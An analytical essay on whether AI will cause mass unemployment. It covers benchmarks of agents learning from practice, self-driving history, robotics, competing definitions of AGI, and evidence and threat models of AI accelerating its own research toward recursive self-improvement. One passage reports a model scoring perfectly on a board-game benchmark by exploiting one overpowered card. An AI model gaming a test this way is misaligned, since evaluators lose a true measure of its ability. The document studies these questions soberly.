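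The practical question is whether the system has the facts about a particular office, client or machine. A satnav with live traffic data can route a driver around a jam, though few people would say that the words "traffic jam" mean anything to it. An employee back from two weeks' holiday understands every word in a project file but may still be wrong about where the project stands. Employers pay for results, so the philosophical question of whether words mean anything to the system does not bear directly on jobs. If a lack of meaning did cause mistakes, tests of the work would reveal them without anyone having to settle that question.

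An AI agent can make mistakes because it lacks knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, a company's system might show that 40 chairs arrived on Friday, and the supplier's invoice might be for 40 chairs. An agent that can see only those two records would pay. The clerk who pays suppliers would phone the warehouse first, knowing that the staff there scan Friday deliveries without opening them and that this supplier often sends too few. Somebody could write down the Friday habit, and an agent with that note would be as well informed as the clerk.

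Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. When the warehouse manager says that all the chairs are there, the clerk can tell from the manager's voice that nobody has looked, but probably couldn't explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

Missing context is partly a problem of access, which firms can fix by recording more and letting agents ask people questions. But when Epoch AI gave models about as much background as a new employee gets, they still fell short on open-ended tasks. In August Epoch AI judged that AI could not yet talk a less-skilled technician through repairing a broken factory machine, which requires continually comparing the manual's description with the actual machine. Models are getting better at such comparisons. Elliot Stewart of Epoch AI reported that by October they had become much better at spotting mistakes in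 furniture assembly.

Nearly every job depends on grounding to some extent, but the barrier is lowest where workers already learn everything they know about the workplace through a screen. Surveys by the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis have found that roughly one in eight full-time US employees works entirely from home. If that share applied to all 163.6 million employed Americans, it would be about 20 million people, twice as many as would need to become unemployed to raise the unemployment rate to 10%. AI's inability to see and hear what happens in an office therefore can't rule out mass unemployment by itself, although it makes a much larger figure less likely.

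A firm could measure the gap by planting false entries in its own records, such as a delivery that never came or a client contact who has left. It would then count how many of these entries AI agents caught before acting on them, and how many experienced staff caught. The gap would be closed if the agents caught as many as the staff without wasting everyone's time with too many questions.

### Learning from experience

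A new employee gets better at a particular job by doing it, and the improvement lasts. Most language models don't learn this way by themselves. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned, and using the model doesn't change them. While working, the model can also draw on its context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window fills up, the software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The model then loses any details the summary leaves out, unless it has saved them in its notes.

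Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether notes are enough. Models repeatedly play the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes up to 21 objectives. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and because it consists almost entirely of cards, so a model that is bad with images can still play it.

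The first results were poor. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs, even though they had the rules and a card database and were encouraged to take notes. An experienced human player had reached 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

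The models kept making the same mistakes. In this game, damage (called fatigue) removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 took 2.1 fatigue a round and got 7.7 rounds a day, not far above the 5.3 that random play would give. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the best deck may score twice as much as the worst and they could use most of the playthroughs to experiment. Opus 4.8 tried only a quarter to a fifth as many decks as two older models.

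When Epoch gave the models an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. So the models had trouble applying lessons as well as drawing them. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, describes a separate study that found a similar weakness. Yingying Guo and four colleagues had 32 students play a total of 709 matches of three competitive games, and tested four AI agents built to improve themselves on the same measures. Over about ten matches, most students shifted from choosing whatever gained the most immediately to planning ahead. By the measure chosen for each game, 29 of the 32 improved. The agents improved only briefly and unevenly. They reflected on their play but couldn't turn the reflections into reusable changes in behaviour.

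Leading models have since begun to learn from practice on EBR-bench. Epoch now calculates a learning score as a model's best score in two playthroughs after eight practice ones, minus its best score in two playthroughs without practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that learning scores in July were around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained two or three. The latest analysis, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

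The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch paid 15 people to play under similar conditions, and 13 stayed long enough to count. Their learning score may be a little too high, because it is the difference between their last two playthroughs and their first two, which they knew were only practice. The test may also understate what the models can do. Generality Labs, which audited it for Epoch, thought the benchmark's handling of notes and compaction held the models back. The auditors also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch declined to make the agents tidy their notes, because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability being tested.

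A player can score highly without the kind of learning that Epoch wants to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch banned the card because otherwise the test would mostly measure whether a player finds a single trick. However, employers also value the ability to find a trick that saves most of the work.

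Some people reply that an AI doesn't need to change its weights if it can keep enough text and write good enough notes. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, give this view some support. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model chose which notes to carry forward and invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9%. OpenAI has also added a feature that lets the model search its earlier messages and tool results for anything missing from its notes.

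Suppose the clerk reads and hears 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens. The largest context windows hold about a million tokens, or roughly 37 working days. A year of 230 working days would need more than six million, so the agent would have to rely on notes or search for most of it. Notes could easily record the Friday habit, but not the skill of hearing doubt in a manager's voice. However, a firm can copy notes to a thousand agents in an afternoon, while every new clerk has to learn the Friday habit separately.

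Developers are also working on ways for models to learn from experience that change their weights. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that the company Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had discovered for itself. The model then beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line tasks that had been kept out of its training. This learning still happens during a training run, so it is closer to an employee taking a course than to learning on the job.

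ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* measures how much agents improve within a single long task. Agents work on each of 134 tasks for at least 12 hours with plenty of feedback, and their rate of improvement has doubled about every three months across generations of models. This is good evidence that agents can learn when they get frequent feedback. The clerk gets much less, and may find out about a wrong payment only when a supplier complains six weeks later.

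Learning from experience matters in most jobs. The typical US employee had been with the same employer for 3.9 years in January 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so an AI that never learned would be competing with people who have had years to improve. Experienced workers have also done better in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Learning from experience matters least in work that people master in a few weeks and often leave within a year, such as data entry or basic telephone support. Those jobs could disappear even if AI remained unable to learn this way.

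An employer could test whether AI agents learn from experience as well as people do by having them do one job for six months with no retraining. To pass, their error rate would have to fall about as much as a new employee's does, and the improvement would have to last when the firm changed its software or suppliers. The recent EBR-bench scores suggest that such a trial is worth running now, whereas in July the result would have been fairly obvious.

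### Edge cases and the history of self-driving cars

An edge case is a rare or unforeseen situation that normal practice and training examples do not cover. Each kind may almost never happen, but there are so many kinds that odd cases come up regularly. Suppose 1% of invoices are odd in some way, and a system is trained on a million invoices. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds of oddity, the training data contains about ten examples of each. If there are 100,000 kinds, it contains examples of only about a tenth of them. A clerk who handles 500 invoices a month gets about five odd ones in both cases, but the work is far harder to automate when there are 100,000 kinds.

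Driving turned out to be more like the second case. Progress on ordinary roads was quick at first. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave desert, and the best entrant covered about 7 of the 142 miles. A year later five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Google started its self-driving project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. By August 2012 its cars had driven 300,000 miles, with a person ready to take over, without a crash under computer control, and confident forecasts followed.

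| Made | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| 2016 | John Zimmer of Lyft: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |

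Three hundred thousand miles was a small sample for measuring deaths, because Americans drive nearly 100 million miles for each road death. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to go without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was as safe as human drivers. The formula is −ln(0.05)/λ, where λ is the number of deaths per mile. Their figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives a distance of 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

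One unforeseen situation can seriously set back a robotaxi company, as happened to Cruise, which was owned mostly by General Motors. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her. Its software then misread the collision as an impact on the car's side, so it followed its usual rule and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the service.

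When Waymo's software is unsure how to handle an unusual case, the car sends a question to a remote worker, who might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a route while the car keeps driving itself. In February 2026 Waymo said that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo also employs people to clean, charge and repair the cars, so this ratio overstates how much labour it saves, but it does show that a system can do most of a job before it can handle every case.

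By then Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. It reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries across 127 million driverless miles, to September 2025, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Waymo's own staff did that analysis, but a study with the insurer Swiss Re provides a useful check by counting liability claims. It found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. The mileage is still too low to establish the death rate, but the evidence on injuries is strong.

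Rare cases still cause problems for self-driving cars. In the autumn of 2025, Austin's school district recorded at least 19 times when Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses, some after the company had sent out a software fix. That December, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some sent requests to remote workers for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late and cars blocked junctions. Remote help works when the cars' problems are independent. A plan to have one person look after 43 AI agents has the same weakness, since a change in the tax rules would cause trouble for all of them at once.

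Rare cases delayed driverless taxis by about eight years after ordinary driving looked nearly solved, but the taxis did arrive. The delay for office work could be shorter. Office mistakes such as a wrong payment rarely kill anyone, so firms can deploy agents much earlier and correct their mistakes afterwards. On the other hand, every car faces much the same physics and traffic law, so Waymo could spend years and billions of dollars on one task. Each office has its own oddities, and few would justify that effort. Much depends on whether general models can reason about cases they have never seen. The games they have recently learned are an encouraging sign, but unlike office work, games have rules that never change partway through.

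Between four and five million Americans, about 3% of the employed, drive trucks, vans, buses or taxis. Even if all of them lost their jobs and found no others, the unemployment rate would rise by less than three percentage points. AI has nearly closed the gap with human drivers for taxis in the cities that Waymo serves. Unusual cases also come up in nearly every other job, and they matter most where a single mistake can do serious harm that is hard to undo, as in medicine, law and finance. An office agent could be tested over a full year, long enough to include a year-end, a software failure and a change in the law. To pass, it would have to make expensive mistakes no more often than the staff do, and need help on few enough cases that one person could oversee dozens of agents.

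### Physical work

Robots need all three abilities and must also be able to handle objects. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new model for controlling robots, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as the company's most capable yet. This vision-language-action model takes in camera images and written instructions and produces movements.

The test most like a real job took place on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid robots picking loose metal brackets out of bins and placing them in containers. One model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time. Google calls the trial a proof of concept, and 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini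 Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google didn't disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was moving.

The robot's usefulness depends on the missing details behind the 96% figure. If 96% is the success rate for each bracket and a container needs ten, the robot fills only about 66% of containers correctly. If it is the rate for each container, the robot may already be useful. Suppose it fills 60 containers an hour and a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure. The robot fails 2.4 times an hour, which takes 4.8 minutes of the worker's time, so one person could look after 12 robots. That works only if something catches the failures before the brackets reach a car. The arrangement would also stop being useful if the robots were several times slower than people, which is possible.

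Results from the laboratory are more uneven. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates for three household tasks.

| Task | Previous model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

Filling the dustpan half the time is not good enough for a cleaning job. But two of these tasks went from impossible to possible or likely in one generation of the model, so the current success rates are a poor guide to the rates in two years.

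General-purpose language models can now control robots as well. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. The rate would probably be lower on a real machine, which has to deal with worn parts, slippery floors and people walking past. The result still suggests that physical skill could improve along with general ability, without a separate decade of work on each kind of robot.

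More jobs depend on physical ability than on anything else AI lacks. Korinek's estimate that only 10–20% of the economy is purely cognitive implies that at least 80% involves some physical work, though often only a little, as when an office worker walks to a meeting. Even a perfect robot would take years to spread, because factories have to build the machines and customers have to pay for them. Amodei's forecast is about office jobs and ends in 2030, so robots matter to it mainly because displaced office workers might look for physical work. Robots are unlikely to have filled most of those physical jobs by then.

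A pilot project can't show that the gap has closed. Better evidence would be a manufacturer buying the robots at full price and running them at line speed for a year on several different jobs, including some the developer hadn't prepared them for. The robots would also have to replace more workers on each shift than are needed to look after them.

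## Whether forecasts of general and self-improving AI rest on evidence or on definitions

Many forecasts of mass unemployment assume that developers will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can. Some researchers expect it by the end of 2027, because AI is already speeding up the research that produces better AI. Measurements support parts of this reasoning, but other parts are true by definition, because of what words like "AGI" mean.

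### A test for forecasts

Observations support an evidential forecast, and later observations could prove it wrong. The conclusion of a definitional forecast already follows from the definition of its key term, so nothing that happens before the deadline could count against it. For example, someone who predicts that the best team will win the league can never be wrong if they always call the winner the best team. A prediction that Arsenal will win the league this season could be wrong, because another team might win.

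A forecast with no deadline, such as Musk's, also fails the test, though it could be true. Definitional statements can still be useful. A doctor needs to know what dose is lethal, for example, but needs other evidence to tell whether a patient has taken one.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suppose a forecaster using this definition predicts that AGI will displace workers by 2030. No employment figure could settle whether the forecaster is right. If most people still have their jobs in 2030, the forecaster can say that AGI hasn't arrived. If a critic points to an impressive system that has displaced nobody, the forecaster can reply that it isn't AGI, because it evidently doesn't outperform people at most work.

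The definition nearly guarantees the conclusion, though a system could outperform people and still cost more than they do, employers could be slow to use it, or customers could prefer a person. But the definition is no evidence of whether or when such a system will exist, which is most of what people want to know. A much narrower forecast can be tested. For example, the forecast that an AI agent will complete 80% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects by the end of 2028, for less than the freelancers charged, would be refuted if the best agent had completed only 60% by then.

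### How definitions move the date

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here. That claim is hard to defend under the charter's definition, because the model completed only 20.8% of the freelance projects. But OpenAI's research pages describe AGI more loosely, as the company's "system that can solve human-level problems". GPT-6 Astra meets that description, since it scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath. US unemployment was 4.1% the month after the launch, so AGI in this looser sense has arrived without mass unemployment.

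Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes about AI, uses a definition between these two. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) counts an AI as AGI if it is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He notes that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. He judged Claude Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", meaning that it is expert-level in many areas but still well behind people in some important ones.

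His examples show what "jagged" means. He asked the model for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas, read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a newsletter telling equipment sales reps about upcoming park and water projects. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced it, but he stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business. He also asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and a later one turned the course into a children's game. The model made each fix in minutes, but it never noticed the problems on its own.

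Small changes in wording can move expert forecasts by decades. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, and the 69-year gap can't be a finding about technology. Researchers probably thought of everything a surgeon or a teacher does only when the question used the word "occupation".

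The survey is now mostly of historical interest. A year earlier, the same questions had produced dates of 2060 and 2164, so the predicted dates were already getting earlier quickly before AI agents spread. The most recent forecasts come from small groups of specialists who expect AGI much sooner but aren't a representative sample of AI researchers.

| Definition of general AI | What its arrival would mean for jobs | Met by December 2026? |
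| --- | --- | --- |
| Solves human-level problems (OpenAI's research pages) | Little by itself | Arguably |
| As good as most experts at most intellectual computer tasks (Mollick) | Large changes in office work, but most jobs include other tasks | "Almost" |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Heavy losses, unless it is expensive or firms are slow to use it | No |
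| Performs every task a human can (Korinek and Suh) | People keep only work where they are cheaper or customers want a person | No |

A forecaster could take the date for AGI from the top of this table and the consequences from the bottom. "AGI will arrive by 2027, and AGI will make human labour unnecessary" may combine two reasonable claims about different systems. The simplest way to catch this is to replace "AGI" with the same definition in both halves of the sentence and see whether it is still believable.

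### I. J. Good's argument

The idea that AI could improve itself goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing as a codebreaker during the Second World War. The modern name for it is recursive self-improvement, which means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. Good set out the argument in a 1965 paper:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
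2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

I. J. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

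Step 3 follows from the first two steps by definition. A machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity can't be worse at one of them, so no experiment could disprove the step. Step 4 isn't true by definition, because a machine that designs better than any person can't necessarily design something much better than itself. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and testing a design takes chips, electricity and time as well as intelligence.

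The argument also gives no reason to think that anyone will build such a machine. In the same paper, Good forecast separately that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build one in the twentieth century. That forecast could be tested, and it was wrong. Its failure doesn't refute the argument, because the argument doesn't depend on a date. For the same reason, the argument can't be used to predict whether an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 or 2127.

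### Returns to research

Whether step 4 is true depends largely on what economists call the returns to research, or *r*. This is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much AI work.

Suppose AI does all the research, so that research speeds up in step with the software. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. But the AI doing the research is now twice as productive, so each doubling takes

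2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 2, this is 0.71, and progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, it is 2, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, even though AI is doing all the work. The dividing line is *r* = 1.

This assumes that the supply of chips for experiments grows as fast as the AI's labour, which is unlikely. The economist Karthik Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

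labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

where research compute is the computing power that runs experiments. If research compute stays fixed while AI labour doubles, research speeds up only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 0.55) times as long as the last, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above about 1.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

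| *r* | Each doubling, relative to the last | Ten doublings take | Each doubling, if research compute is fixed | Ten doublings then take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months | 0.97 | 4.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years | 1.37 | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 510 years | 2.73 | 6,700 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. For *r* = 2 the first formula also implies infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which is impossible. At some point *r* would have to fall as researchers ran out of improvements to find, so research can't speed up without limit. The outcome depends on how many doublings happen before *r* drops below the dividing line.

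Nobody has measured *r* well enough to say whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion or a slowdown. In 2025 Tom Davidson and a colleague at the research organisation Forethought put its plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for either. Accepting step 4 and ruling out an explosion are therefore both guesses about *r*.

The limits on research could be stricter than Greenblatt's formula implies. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that if the other parts of research are a strict bottleneck, Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster coding. If researchers spend half their time on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would at most double their output. Kwa's colleagues disagree with some of these assumptions. O'Shei (2026) adds in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of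 days still have to wait for cluster time, power and clean data.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

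The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
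| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is catching up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Even the phrase "twice as fast" depends partly on a convention because an index of this kind, unlike distance or weight, has no natural unit. The formula that turns test scores into points determines whether a ten-point gain near the top is the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain lower down. METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and that the link between these scores and ability in messier work is uncertain.

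Still, the measurement could have come out differently, and several people who follow the subject closely expected it to. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times six weeks earlier. A result that informed people thought unlikely is strong evidence. The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the measurement, because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

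METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But training compute is only the computing power that produces the finished model, and experiments also use computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly got more productive would also buy them more chips for experiments. If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula credits 55% of the extra progress to labour. Applying that to METR's 80% gives AI a share of 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half. The disagreement is partly about what counts as "due to AI", because a company that buys more chips so that its AI can run more experiments has arguably sped up because of AI.

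Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress takes much more than a doubling of research labour. Progress comes from both better algorithms and more training compute, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

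The agreement between ten and twelve is encouraging but weak support. Cotra's estimate could easily have come out at five or twenty under slightly different assumptions, and METR (2026) judged in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Returns also diminish severely in Cotra's calculation, where ten times as much labour produces only twice as much progress. That doesn't rule out an explosion, because AI labour can grow far more than tenfold, but labour has to keep growing quickly just to maintain the faster pace.

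*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life" that it might soon. For now, people using AI are improving AI faster than before, which is a weaker claim than that AI is improving itself.

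### What OpenAI measured

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as an AI that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By OpenAI's own figures, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with the work of an intern but would be disappointing for an independent researcher.

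By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day its researchers worked, and each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since records began in January 2025. The company's supply of chips had also grown a great deal, so agents don't account for all of the increase in experiments. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' work. People set the research priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

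OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title, estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

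OpenAI's 46% success rate looks low beside METR's estimate that GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person about a week. METR's tasks are tidier than the work OpenAI's researchers give to AI. OpenAI also uses an AI classifier to estimate success, so its figures are less certain than METR's. But Epoch AI also found a gap between prepared and real tasks in trials of its own staff's work, and this gap is a reason to discount forecasts that extend benchmark trends directly to research.

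The trend is still steep. If the 23-point gain between March and October repeated, agents would complete about 70% of such tasks by May 2027. A result near 50% would suggest that the remaining tasks were much harder, though researchers might also be giving agents harder work as they improve. To tell which, OpenAI would have to keep a fixed sample of October's tasks and run each new model on it.

### Anthropic's threshold

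Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company crosses it when it observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI doing the research plausibly explains the speedup.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a factor above two "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning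 threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. This is sensible for a safety rule, since a company that waited for proof might act too late. But a headline saying that AI has "dramatically accelerated" Anthropic's research would report a forecast as an observation. The same models might not have crossed the threshold if the rule had covered only what Anthropic "observes". METR's estimate of the pace is better evidence because it concerns progress that has already happened.

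OpenAI now writes about recursive self-improvement much as it used to write about AGI. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, joked in September that it was the company's "new AGI". Like "AGI", the term is ambiguous. It could mean that AI writes most of the code for its successor, as it already does at leading laboratories, or that AI improves itself with no human help, which it does not yet do.

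### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. After METR's report, its members moved their forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Three months earlier, even the member who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

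They put several methods side by side:

| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Continue the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's chart of how many research tasks AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
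| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not fully independent, because nearly all of them depend on data about one company over one year. If METR's estimate of the pace is too high, several of the dates are too early.

The best reason to take the group seriously is that its members make testable forecasts and then check them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, events that the scenario fits into twelve months would take sixteen. They also reported that their own model had failed, having given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied by November. On that measure, actual progress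 is five months ahead of the scenario.

Other parts of the forecast are harder to check. The Superhuman AI Researcher is defined as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than keep a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. No company will ever face that choice, so people could disagree about whether the milestone had been reached. The group's earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, has a similar definition. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that it was unclear what time horizon would correspond to it, or whether any would.

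The forecast date depends on how forecasters translate a measurement into a milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the middle estimate for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data on time horizons. But Kokotajlo had also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, measured at 80% success, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That may well have been good judgment, but it would have moved the date even if the measurements had stayed the same.

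The group's members give the second milestone, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. They describe it both as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The second description follows from the first only if a job is no more than its tasks, which Garicano and others deny. The forecast of what AI will be able to do rests on evidence, but the definition simply assumes that this ability is enough to automate jobs.

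A probability near 50% is also hard to refute. If no such AI exists on 1 January 2028, that will not prove a forecaster wrong for having said 50%, or 35%. Judging forecasters requires many forecasts with known outcomes, so the group's graded predictions for 2025 are a better test of its forecasting than any single date.

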